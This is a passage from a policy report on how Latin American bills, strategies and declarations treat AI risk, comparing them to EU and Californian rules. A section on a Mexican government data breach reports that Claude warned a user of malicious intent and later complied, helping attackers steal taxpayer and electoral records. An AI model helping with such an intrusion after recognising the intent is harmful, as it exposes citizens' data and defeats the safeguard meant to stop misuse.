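The bill made deployers of high-risk systems responsible for impact assessments. A recruitment firm in Medellín that used Boreal's model to rank applicants would have had to describe the system, analyse the quality of its data, measure its accuracy and explain how people would supervise it, and repeat the assessment at least once a year. Article 6 expressly exempted every system that was not high-risk, so Boreal's general assistant would not have needed one.

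The recruitment firm would have needed information from Boreal for its own assessment. Article 5 partly addressed this by tying each party's duties to its role and its ability to control the risk. The science ministry would have had 24 months to write the technical details, and it could have used them to require developers to share information.

The bill made the same ministry the National Authority for AI. The ministry could issue binding opinions on a system's level of risk and set extra requirements for high-risk or prohibited systems when those systems threatened rights, safety or well-being. Other authorities had the power to suspend a system. The rapporteurs' summary mentions fines and the temporary suspension or closure of systems for serious breaches. It names the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce as supervisor for data protection, competition and consumer rights, but none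 of these fields clearly covers an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### A missing chapter on general-purpose models

Colombians who commented on the bill noticed the gap. Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor's *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026) collects proposals from a forum run by the Universidad de los Andes and the Universidad Externado in Bogotá. The organisers sent it to Congress on 26 March 2026. The comments address the government's original bill, but the rapporteurs had left its articles on scope, risk levels and impact assessment unchanged.

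One participant listed ten gaps, including no duties for general-purpose models, no incident reporting and no adversarial testing for high-risk systems. They also thought the maximum fine of 3,000 monthly minimum wages might not deter large companies. That is about $1 million to $1.5 million, similar to California's maximum for a single violation. A professor at a public university added that general-purpose models make it harder to trace who is responsible for a harm. She proposed a national protocol to measure the probability, scale, severity and irreversibility of each risk. Irreversibility would be a valuable criterion for models with downloadable weights.

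These were individual contributions. The forum set up a working group for each chapter of the bill, but nobody joined the one on definitions, where a definition of general-purpose models would have belonged. The working groups agreed on other points relevant to imported models. One wanted the law to cover systems that "puedan generar" (may generate) effects in Colombia, as well as those that already do. It also wanted Colombia to regulate AI where people use it, because the country produces little large-scale AI.

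A technology unit that took part made the same observation more precisely, saying that Colombian organisations do not build foundation models but connect to them through APIs, adapt them or link them to their own documents. It therefore wanted to delete the word "físicamente" (physically) from the scope, in case companies used it to escape responsibility. The condition about effects in Colombia would have covered most of those companies anyway.

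The groups agreed most strongly about the authority. They thought that the science ministry should not both promote and regulate AI, and that it lacked specialised staff, laboratories, testing tools and a dedicated budget. Such a ministry would probably have struggled to scrutinise a frontier developer's safety report. Members disagreed about whether risk management should be compulsory from the start, and some preferred a gradual approach.

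### Why the bill lapsed, and what replaced it

Petro had asked Congress to treat Bill 043 as urgent, but it died on 19 June 2026 without a debate or a vote, according to Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia*. It could not carry over into the next legislature because Congress's rules allow that only for bills that have passed a first debate. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC No. 16* (2026) reviews the technology bills that did carry over.

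The technology industry's association had asked Congress to shelve the bill. Lozano reports that the association argued that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4% of those use AI. This is a reasonable objection to requiring yearly impact assessments from a small recruitment firm, but a weak objection to duties for frontier developers, since no small Colombian company trains a frontier model.

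Congress also had a crowded agenda. In *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) counted 716 AI rules and draft rules in 23 countries and territories by 3 July 2026, 101 of them Colombian. Gutiérrez doubts that legislatures have the "ancho de banda" (bandwidth) to discuss so many proposals seriously. Narrower proposals have done better. Colombia's Law 2502 of 2025 deals with impersonation using AI, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in July 2026.

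Bill 042, the main rival to the government's bill, came from the opposition. Senators Carlos Eduardo Guevara of the MIRA party and Esteban Quintero of the Centro Democrático reported on it. The bill would create a general framework to "orientar" (guide) the development, adoption and ethical use of AI, along with research and training (Guevara Villabón and Quintero Cardona, 2025, *Informe de Ponencia para Primer Debate del Proyecto de Ley No. 042*). That verb suggests encouragement more than obligation, and the stated purpose does not single out advanced models. The bill was still before the committee when Gaceta del Congreso (2026) listed it. If it had no first debate by June, it lapsed as well.

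In October 2026, Lozano counted two AI bills in the new Congress, one filed in the Chamber of Representatives in July and another from Senator John Amaya. He describes both as concerned with risk and algorithmic discrimination. Rodriguez Pinarete (2026), in *John Amaya arranca su gestión en el Congreso con tres proyectos*, reports that Amaya wants a general law on the development, implementation and use of AI. Covering development would at least let Congress add duties for model developers without changing the law's subject.

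Another text, Bill 025 of 2026, may be the Chamber bill. A lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) says it largely repeats Bill 043 but changes the principles on local knowledge and free competition. If it has kept the old definitions and risk levels, it has the same gap on general-purpose models. Another lawyer told Semana that President Abelardo de la Espriella's government, which took office in August, would probably not support the text as it stands because it could harm the industry.

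The new government might still accept a short law on the most capable models, the kind that would also suit Chile or Mexico. This law could keep the old bill's scope, its coverage of model developers and its duty to be open about capabilities.

### Colombia's national AI policy

Colombia has a national AI policy that does not depend on a bill. The government adopted it in February 2025 as CONPES 4144, named after the council that approves economic and social policy. It assigns work to public bodies up to 2030 under six headings, including ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, and risk mitigation. The rapporteurs of Bill 043 treated the policy as a starting point for building scientific and institutional capacity, and argued that the country still lacked clear legal rules.

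The policy could still help with frontier models, since a ministry with a budget for AI skills could train people to read a developer's safety framework. But a CONPES document directs the executive and imposes no duties on private companies, so Boreal could ignore it without breaking any rule.

### Uruguay's strategy and the Council of Europe convention

Uruguay has put coordination before regulation. Its Law 20.212 of 2023 directed Agesic, the digital government agency attached to the presidency, to prepare a national strategy on data and AI for the public and private sectors. The resulting strategy covers 2024 to 2030. The mandate covers AI as a whole, with no separate category for general-purpose models. Agesic can guide ministries and propose rules, but the strategy does not authorize it to order a developer to test a model.

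Older laws still apply. Uruguay's 2008 data protection law lets people challenge decisions that significantly affect them and are based on an evaluation of their personal data, but this right does not cover a model's dangerous capabilities.

An advantage of a strategy for a country of about 3.5 million people is that Agesic can revise it much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. But a strategy gives developers no legal reason to cooperate. If Agesic wanted to know whether a new model could disable a power grid, it would depend on the developer's goodwill or on what the company had published elsewhere.

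Uruguay's most important legal step may therefore be signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It signed in 2025, the first Latin American country to do so, but does not appear to have ratified the treaty. A country that has signed but not ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but does not yet have to carry out its obligations. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

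The convention regulates "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" and has no chapter on general-purpose models. Its definition of an AI system is wide enough to include a chatbot. Article 16 requires ratifying countries to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Countries must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

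This goes further than Colombia's bill because it expressly includes preventing risks and testing for them. It could also cover Boreal's virus problem. The convention's research exemption is narrower than those in the EU act and Brazil's bill. The convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore cover a test in which an agent might break into a hospital's network.

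But the convention binds states, so Boreal would have no duties until Uruguay wrote them into its own law or took other measures. Each country can apply the convention's main obligations to private companies or address their risks in some other appropriate way, so a government could argue that a voluntary code was enough. Countries report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their performance but cannot fine them. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

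Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru also took part in the negotiations, so they may sign. For a country that has struggled to write its own rules, ratifying would commit it to managing AI risks and leave the details to its legislature, but would not provide the staff to do the work.

### Costa Rica's bills and strategy

In Costa Rica, legislators have filed at least three general AI bills. Legislators produced the first, file 23.771 of May 2023, by asking ChatGPT to draft a law in line with the constitution. The bill proposed a regulatory body guided by principles such as accountability, explainability and bias prevention. Like Uruguay's data protection law, these principles mainly suit systems that make decisions about people.

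The second bill, file 23.919, is about promoting AI responsibly, and the third, file 24.484, is about implementing AI systems. None of the three appears to set a separate duty for general-purpose models. The word "sistemas" in the third bill's title suggests that it covers the finished product, as in Brazil, but such a rule might not affect the company that trained the underlying model.

Costa Rica's science and technology ministry produced the national AI strategy for 2024 to 2027 and presented it as the first in Central America. The strategy sets out plans for ethical use, skills, research and public services. Like the policies of Colombia and Uruguay, it guides public bodies and leaves private developers free to decide what to test. Costa Rica has been a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) since 2021 and already works with member governments that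 have more technical staff. If it wanted to go further, it could ask them for help in reading developers' safety documents.

### Declarations without duties

Latin American and Caribbean ministers have tried to coordinate their policies through three main declarations. They adopted the first in Santiago in October 2023, "to promote ethical artificial intelligence", and agreed to work towards a regional council on AI. The Santiago declaration builds on a 2021 recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The Cartagena declaration of August 2024 covers governance, AI ecosystems and education. The third, adopted in Montevideo in October 2024, added a roadmap for regional cooperation. Researchers had issued an unrelated Montevideo declaration on AI in March 2023, which represents the views of its signatories, not of governments.

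None of the ministerial declarations sets a capability threshold, requires a developer to test a general-purpose model or creates a body that could demand documents. They treat AI mainly as a matter of ethics, rights and development. They are political commitments that do not legally bind governments and place no obligations on developers.

The regional declarations are useful mainly for the cooperation they propose. A regional council could read each major developer's safety report once and send every member a summary, so 20 ministries would not each have to hire the same specialists. Governments could politically justify starting this work by citing the existing declarations, and they would not need a treaty if they used only published documents.

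The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino), made up of members of national legislatures, approves model laws that each country may copy, change or ignore. A model law on AI with a chapter on general-purpose models could save small legislatures much of the drafting. Boreal would have no obligations under it until a national legislature passed its own version.

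## Do the region's laws and strategies deal with catastrophic misuse or loss of control?

Latin American laws and national strategies contain very little on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Brazil has planned a small research centre on AI risks, and several governments have signed international statements that name these dangers. But no government in the region runs an institute that tests frontier models, even though attackers reportedly used American models to steal data from Mexican agencies. Governments have done more about autonomous weapons. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states jointly called for a treaty on them in 2023.

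### What the legal texts contain

*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum article by a Brazilian researcher, examines how the region's main AI bills and laws treat catastrophic risk. It finds no compute threshold or provision on loss of control in any of them. It describes the bans on autonomous weapons in Brazil's bill and Peru's rules as the closest the region comes to naming a catastrophe.

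Proposals in Mexico and Brazil address these dangers to a limited extent. A Mexican Senate proposal would ban operating autonomous systems capable of seriously harming people, and Brazil's bill would require companies to report incidents that endanger life or interrupt critical infrastructure. But both texts are still proposals, and neither would require anyone to test a model for these dangers.

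Older law covers part of the gap on catastrophic misuse. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Argentina and Peru have all joined the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons, which oblige them to stop people on their territory from making such weapons. The conventions do not require anyone to check whether a new AI model makes these weapons easier to make.

### The money in Brazil's AI plan

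Brazil's AI plan projects R$23.03 billion of investment between 2024 and 2028. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, a government council, published the proposal, *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), in July 2024. The final version, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), came out around June 2025, according to IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025). A document from the Brazilian Senate's science committee (Senado Federal) treats the plan and an older AI strategy as the country's current AI policy.

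The plan's main text does not discuss biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. The risks it covers include disinformation, job losses, biased systems, energy use and cybersecurity. It also raises the question of who is legally responsible when a model makes a mistaken decision and carries it out by itself. It gives "the mitigation of global risks" as a reason for international cooperation, but does not specify any of these risks.

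Five actions in the 2024 proposal could still help with severe risks:

| Action | Purpose | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | AI tools to detect and respond to cyberattacks on the government | R$72 million |
| 50 | Guides to responsible AI | R$0.5 million |
| 51 | A national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI | R$40 million |
| 53 | A research network to support AI governance | R$26 million |
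| 54 | A network of experts for international debates on AI | R$25 million |

Together they come to about 0.7% of the plan. The cybersecurity money is for defence. The government wanted to train the security teams of all the federal bodies concerned by 2026 and install detection tools in all those bodies by 2027. These measures would help against any attacker, including one with a frontier model, and they don't require the model developer's cooperation.

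The centre in action 51 has the most relevant mandate, to research the risks, safety, transparency and reliability of AI. Its R$40 million (roughly $7 million) would be a grant from the national science fund, according to a Brazilian government funding table. By comparison, the 2024 proposal lists R$92.5 million in repayable funding for a company that makes corporate chatbots. The proposal allowed 120 days to set up the centre and another six months to publish a study on AI risks. Almost a year later, the final plan still described the centre as yet to be created.

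A budget of R$40 million could pay for a useful team, since running existing tests on a new model costs far less than training one. The centre's name is a bigger concern, because algorithmic transparency usually means explaining how a system reached a decision about a person. The centre could do that work well for years without checking whether a chatbot helps people grow a virus.

### Would Brazil set up a safety institute?

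An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in 2023. Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed one for Brazil, the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. It would give technical advice but not regulate, and it would suit a country that mostly adopts models built elsewhere. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* notes that the proposed institute has no legal mandate or budget.

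CEBRI attributes the added word "opportunities" to a shift in the international debate, including growing concern that talk of existential threats exaggerates the risks. It also notes that the British institute has dropped "safety" from its name. The name change is weak evidence for a softer approach, because the British replaced the word with "security" and said they would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

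According to the same article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brazil announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that it would build its own institute, focused on environmental applications. The institute could later run other tests, but testing frontier chatbots requires different specialists than testing deforestation models.

A bill from the Brazilian presidency might provide some money for infrastructure to assess the safety of AI applications and models. IAB Nacional (2026), the national lawyers' institute, reproduces the relevant article, under which federal bodies "poderão" (may) support such infrastructure. A government with other priorities could therefore ignore the provision.

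### Chile, Mexico, Argentina and Peru

Of the other four countries, Chile adopted a national AI policy in 2021 and updated it in 2024, and Peru has approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030. Argentina's national plan dates from 2019. The government has changed twice since then, and President Milei's government has concentrated on attracting investment. In Mexico, the Senate's AI commission was still preparing a national plan in April 2026.

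None of the four runs a safety institute. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes extreme risks as largely unconsidered across the region. A strategy that named biological weapons as a risk would still have little effect if the responsible ministry had nobody to test models.

Chile has gained experience building a language model through LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by its national AI centre, CENIA, and trained on texts from the region in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. There appear to be no published tests of LatamGPT for dangerous capabilities. It is not a frontier model, so the danger is probably small, but testing it would give Chilean researchers practice for testing more capable models.

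### Summits, expert panels and the United Nations

Some of these governments have endorsed international warnings about AI that they left out of their own bills. Brazil and Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Chile and Mexico joined a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that gave two examples of severe risk: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. That month, Chile's government sent Congress an AI bill with no rules for general-purpose models.

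Later summits had broader agendas. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and work. By the New Delhi summit a year later, the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "impact". None of these texts is legally binding, so Chile was free to leave models out of its bill. But a legislator who wants to add them can point out that the government has already acknowledged the risk.

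Brazil, Chile and Mexico each nominated a member of the panel that advised on the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI published in January 2025. However, no Latin American government has joined the international network of AI safety institutes, even as an observer. Kenya is a member, so countries without a frontier developer can take part.

Brazil has put more effort into forums where developing countries have more influence. In July 2025 it hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, where leaders adopted a statement on AI governance that gave the United Nations the central role and emphasised development and digital sovereignty. Costa Rica and Spain led the UN negotiations that created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. A small ministry can use their reports for free,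 but the panel cannot make a developer hand over unpublished test results.

*Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, says near-term cooperation is likely to work best on training, incident reporting and shared risk classifications, which governments can do without giving away sensitive details or computing power. It describes rapid agreement in Latin America as less likely, citing the lack of a regional framework, fragmented institutions, tight budgets and dependence on foreign technology companies.

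### The theft of Mexican government data

Other governments in the region could learn from an incident in Mexico. In late February 2026, the Israeli cybersecurity start-up Gambit Security reported that attackers had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to break into Mexican government networks. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that they took 150 gigabytes of tax and electoral data, including 195 million taxpayer records. That is more records than Mexico has people, so the total presumably includes companies, old entries or duplicates.

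Accounts of the attack differ on how many people carried it out and how long it lasted. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes one unknown user who was active for about a month from December 2025. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group that broke into nine federal and state agencies and continued until mid-February. The OECD incident database entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), is a machine-written summary and adds no independent evidence.

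All of these accounts rely on Gambit, which has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such attacks. The best support from another source is that Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to a news report quoted by the security expert Schneier in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Someone therefore very likely misused Claude against Mexican agencies, but Anthropic's response does not establish how much data the attackers took.

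The reported harm is serious but far below the level that California's law treats as catastrophic. People directed the attack, so it was not a case of loss of control either. But Gambit's researchers found that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent and later complied. If its safeguards can fail this way during a data theft, governments have good reason to ask how well they would hold against someone who wants to attack a power grid.

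There is no sign that the breach led to legislation, and Mexico still had no general AI law in December 2026. Valverde mentions poor management of login credentials and reports pressure on the authorities to adopt "zero trust" security, in which a network keeps checking every user and device.

In November, Rodríguez (2026) argued in *La IA no se rebeló* that a lack of controls and regulation exposes Latin America. The Mexican case supports the point about controls more clearly than the one about regulation, because better-protected credentials might have limited the theft without any AI law. A legal duty on developers to warn a government under attack would also help. But Anthropic seems to have investigated only after Gambit raised the alarm, so a law would have to require developers to look for such misuse as well as report it.

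### How the region acted on autonomous weapons

Latin American governments have been much more active on autonomous weapons. On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on them. Twenty-nine states took part, and 33 issued the Belén Communiqué, according to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*. The communiqué called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

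The conference dealt directly with a form of loss of control. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023), president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that unconstrained use of these weapons risks "the loss of control over the use of force". This concern is narrower than the fear that an AI agent might escape its developer, but both involve machines that people cannot stop in time.

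Diplomats had been discussing the weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, names India, Russia and the United States among the few countries that resisted a new treaty. The communiqué helped make it normal to work on the issue outside those talks and brought in Caribbean states that had no seat in them, according to *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Article 36 also notes that the communiqué set no specific roadmap.

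The ICRC lists three more regional statements from 2023: a resolution by the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, a communiqué by the Central American governments and a resolution by the Central American Parliament. In December of that year, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty in force.

The region may have acted here partly because it had done something similar before. In 1967, Latin American countries that had no nuclear weapons agreed in the Treaty of Tlatelolco to keep them out of the region. It may also have helped that the communiqué's demand was simple and that the ICRC and an international campaign had spent years preparing the arguments. A weapons treaty also binds governments, the main buyers of weapons, whereas private companies in other countries build frontier models. Still, the communiqué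 is evidence that 33 states, most of which build little of the technology, can agree on a severe risk before it has harmed them.

### Which risks should come first?

Many people who work on AI in Latin America think discrimination, surveillance and labour conditions should come first. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* traces part of this view to the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. An essay published by Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, quotes the complaint that audits of AI systems put the main burden of holding algorithms to account on those with the fewest resources.

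Recent investment has added to these concerns. El Mostrador's *Sudamérica podría ser un “laboratorio de pruebas” para la IA* (2026) reports on data centres and surveillance software from American companies. Experts warn in the article that South American states could lose technological autonomy and the capacity to govern if they depend on foreign suppliers. African critics make the related point, in Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, that international safety work measures what models can do, while many harms come from the institutions that use them.

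This position has a practical advantage because it focuses a government's limited time on problems it can solve. A Latin American government can order its own police to stop using a facial recognition system, but it has far less influence over how a company in California trains a model.

Others reply that countries which import AI also face its dangers and have little say in which models companies release. A virus engineered with a model's help would spread to Lima even if no one there had helped build the model. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu argues that developing countries in general should take an interest in the most advanced systems. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which drafts governance proposals for Spanish-speaking countries, has published *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, a report on how the region manages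 such risks.

*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* also takes this side, and adds that the region may be unusually exposed because safeguards often work less well outside English and poorly protected health and biological databases could help someone cause an epidemic. Its evidence on language includes MiJaBench, a Brazilian test in English and Portuguese, which found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. This is good evidence that safeguards are inconsistent, but the test does not measure whether models give more help with weapons in Portuguese than in English.

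Almost every bill in the region is about present harms, and Brazil's plan gives 0.4% of its money to regulation and governance of every kind. The region's laws and budgets so far give little support to the fear that catastrophic risks will draw attention away from present harms. The region's safety researchers depend mostly on foreign donors, especially one American philanthropic organisation that has given about $800,000, by the same article's estimate. Its author admits that this dependence makes local institutions wary of serving someone else's agenda. A commenter who had studied the options in Chile doubted that local projects were the best use of people's time, and thought most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the EU.

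The two sides also share some concerns. The article cites the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI makes their participation unnecessary. Latin Americans who worry about dependence on foreign technology will recognise the problem. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation represents Latin America in a project on AI safety and the "global majority" at Brookings (2025), a US think tank. One article in the project's series argues that leaving out other languages and cultures makes AI systems less robust (Brookings), and another argues that Latin America should approach AI safety from its own perspective, with specific guardrails to protect human rights (Brookings).

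Testing models in the region's languages would help address both everyday harms and dangerous misuse. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Guaraní, Guaraní speakers get a worse product and attackers can use the language to get around the safeguards. Brazil's planned centre could begin with Portuguese, and the same staff could check how a model treats applicants for benefits and whether it helps someone attack a hospital.

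## How much do these texts borrow from European and US rules?

Brazil's Senate took most of its wording on general-purpose AI from Europe, mainly from a 2023 draft that European legislators later rewrote. Chile's 2024 bill and Peru's regulation follow the European practice of sorting AI uses by risk, but leave out the European rules on models. Almost nothing in any of the three texts comes from US laws on frontier models. Trade disputes and lobbying in 2025 and 2026 may have delayed some of the region's texts, but there is little evidence that they changed particular clauses.

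### Five texts compared

The table lists answers to the six questions for examining a bill. The Chilean column shows the government's 2024 bill, which the Chamber of Deputies later shortened.

| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Brazil's Senate text | Chile's 2024 bill | Peru's regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define general-purpose AI? | Yes, as a model | Yes, as a "foundation model" | Yes, as a system | No | No |
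| Does it set a threshold? | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No; developers assess systemic risk themselves | No | No |
| Does it put duties on the model's developer? | Yes, including tests and risk reduction for the top tier | Yes, mainly publication and incident reports | Yes, mainly documentation | Very few, unless the developer also provides the finished system | Some, but often without saying whether developer or deployer must act |
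| Does it define systemic risk? | Yes, by a model's capabilities | It defines "catastrophic risk", by deaths, injuries and damage | Yes, by effects on fundamental rights | No | No |
| Does it name catastrophic misuse? | Not in its articles, but an explanatory paragraph and a voluntary code do | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes | No, but it bans autonomous weapons | No | No, but it bans autonomous lethal capacity in civilian life |
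| Who enforces it? | The AI Office | California's attorney general | The ANPD and sector regulators | The data protection agency | A secretariat that cannot impose fines |

Chile and Peru both followed the part of the EU AI Act that ranks uses by risk, which the European Commission designed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Neither copied the act's chapter on general-purpose models, although it was available to both. The European Parliament approved the final act in March 2024, two months before President Boric sent Chile's bill to Congress. Peru published its regulation in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties on model providers began to apply.

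*The Rise of AI Authorities?* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) reports that the preamble to Chile's older bill, from April 2023, names the EU act as the basis for its provisions. Yet the bill would have required a national commission's permission before anyone developed, sold or used any AI system. No European draft included such a requirement.

### The European draft behind Brazil's text

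The EU act went through several versions. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added general-purpose systems to the Commission's proposal. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own amendments, including a single article of duties for developers of "foundation models" of any size. The final act replaced that article with two tiers of duties.

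Much of article 30 in the National Congress's revised text of Brazil's bill reads like a translation of the European Parliament's 2023 article.

| Clause in Brazil's text | Closest European text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a general-purpose system | Final act and Parliament's draft | Combines the final act's link between system and model with Parliament's phrase about uses the developer did not design for |
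| Document the risks that cannot be mitigated | Parliament's draft | Nearly the same words |
| Use only datasets under adequate data governance | Parliament's draft | Nearly the same words, with Brazilian data protection law added |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Final act | Parliament's draft covered only copyrighted data |
| Apply standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste | Parliament's draft | Nearly the same words, in the same order |
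| Cover standalone models, open-source licences and services | Parliament's draft | The same list, in the same order |
| Cooperate with companies that use an API | Explanatory paragraph in Parliament's draft | The same purpose and duration, but Brazil makes it a duty |
| Use codes of practice to show compliance | Final act | A similar rule |

The energy clause is the clearest case. Brazil's senators kept a duty to reduce energy use that the EU had dropped. The final EU act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption but leaves reductions to voluntary codes.

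The borrowing also explains why article 30 oddly covers a "system" even when the developer supplies it as a standalone model. The European sentence was about models, and Brazil's drafters replaced "model" with "system" at the beginning and left the rest almost unchanged.

By June 2024, when Senator Gomes presented his section on general-purpose AI, the final European wording had been public for months. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, calls Brazil's reliance on the EU act a deliberate policy choice. But the section uses an outdated draft, which makes it less clear how deliberate each clause was. The drafters may have preferred Parliament's shorter list or worked from notes made in 2023.

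Either way, the choice weakened the bill. The European Parliament had written its list of duties for every foundation model. In November 2024 Gomes limited the Brazilian list to systems with systemic risk, a term the final EU act uses for its upper tier. But he did not add that tier's duties, such as adversarial testing and protecting the model from intruders.

Brazil also left out the strongest parts of Parliament's article. The European draft required developers to reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks and to reach appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity, which outside experts could help to assess. The duty to mitigate had a close equivalent in article 31 of the Brazilian text, which the Senate later deleted. The drafters seem to have divided one European paragraph between two articles, putting documentation in article 30 and mitigation in article 31.

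### Where Brazil departs from the EU

Brazil's definition of systemic risk is its own, but the term was already in the original 2023 bill. The text is in *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. One of its principles was to prevent and mitigate "systemic risks" from intentional or unintentional uses of AI and from its unforeseen effects. That would have been a good starting point for rules on misuse and loss of control. The Senate's version of the principle mentions only "risks and damages", and the new definition of systemic risk refers to fundamental rights.

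The lack of a compute threshold may come from the same European draft, since Parliament's article had none. The Senate removed the large-scale-use criterion, which was at least a rough measure of scale. In the 2023 bill, that criterion took account of the number of people affected, the area covered, and the duration and frequency of use.

Brazil's bill is stricter than the EU act on ordinary open-source models and about equally strict on dangerous ones. The bill's compulsory preliminary assessment has no express exception for open licences, whereas the EU act exempts ordinary open models from some duties. A university in Recife that released a small language model might have to assess it unless the authorities granted a waiver or applied one of the lighter regimes the bill allows.

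The 2023 bill gave everyone affected by any AI system the right to an explanation, normally within 15 days, and to contest decisions that significantly affected them. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) identifies this as a difference from the EU, as well as the bill's risk assessment and governance duties, which applied to all AI systems. The Senate kept the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone, but limited explanation, challenge and human review to high-risk systems and replaced the 15 days with a "reasonable" period. The result is closer to the EU act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems.

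The most important departure for model developers is that the Senate text would require companies to pay copyright owners for works used to train commercial AI systems. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still described this requirement as part of the bill in November 2026. The amount would depend partly on the company's size, and owners could refuse to let developers use their work. Research institutions, libraries and museums would be exempt if they had lawful access to the works and no commercial purpose.

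European law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. Owners can use the opt-out to negotiate a licence, but the act does not require developers to pay them. Chile's 2024 bill was more favourable to developers because it allowed such copying without permission or payment.

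Under Brazil's payment rule, foreign owners who live outside Brazil would receive money only if their country offered Brazilians equivalent protection. Because US law has no comparable right to payment, an American developer could have to pay Brazilian newspapers while American newspapers received nothing.

### The bill's Brazilian roots

The bill draws on Brazil's 2018 data protection law as well as European drafts. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, points out that principles from that law reappear in the bill. Article 40 of the bill, on codes of good practice, also follows article 50 of the law almost phrase by phrase. Both let companies or their associations write rules on complaints, security, technical standards and education, and both describe a governance programme adapted to the company's size.

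The rule on evidence comes from older Brazilian law. Article 37 of the AI bill requires judges to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or would find it too hard to prove the case. Brazil's 1990 consumer code lets judges do this for consumers, and its data protection law has a similar rule. For someone harmed by a general-purpose model, article 37 could matter more than article 30, because the developer would have to show that it was not at fault. In 2022 the EU proposed making it easier for victims of AI to prove their cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

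Some of the bill's general language comes from the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Both texts list free enterprise, free competition and consumer protection among their foundations, and both protect plurality and the development of personality.

Saverino and colleagues see one of these domestic sources, the data protection law, as itself a product of European influence. The consumer code is harder to explain that way because it predates the EU's data protection rules. Brazilian legislators are still using consumer law to regulate AI. In June 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, which provides for human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

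The parts on victims, courts and complaints come from Brazilian law, and Brazilian lawyers had decades of experience with these subjects. Brazil had no law on powerful models, so the section on them comes almost entirely from European rules.

### Traces of US rules

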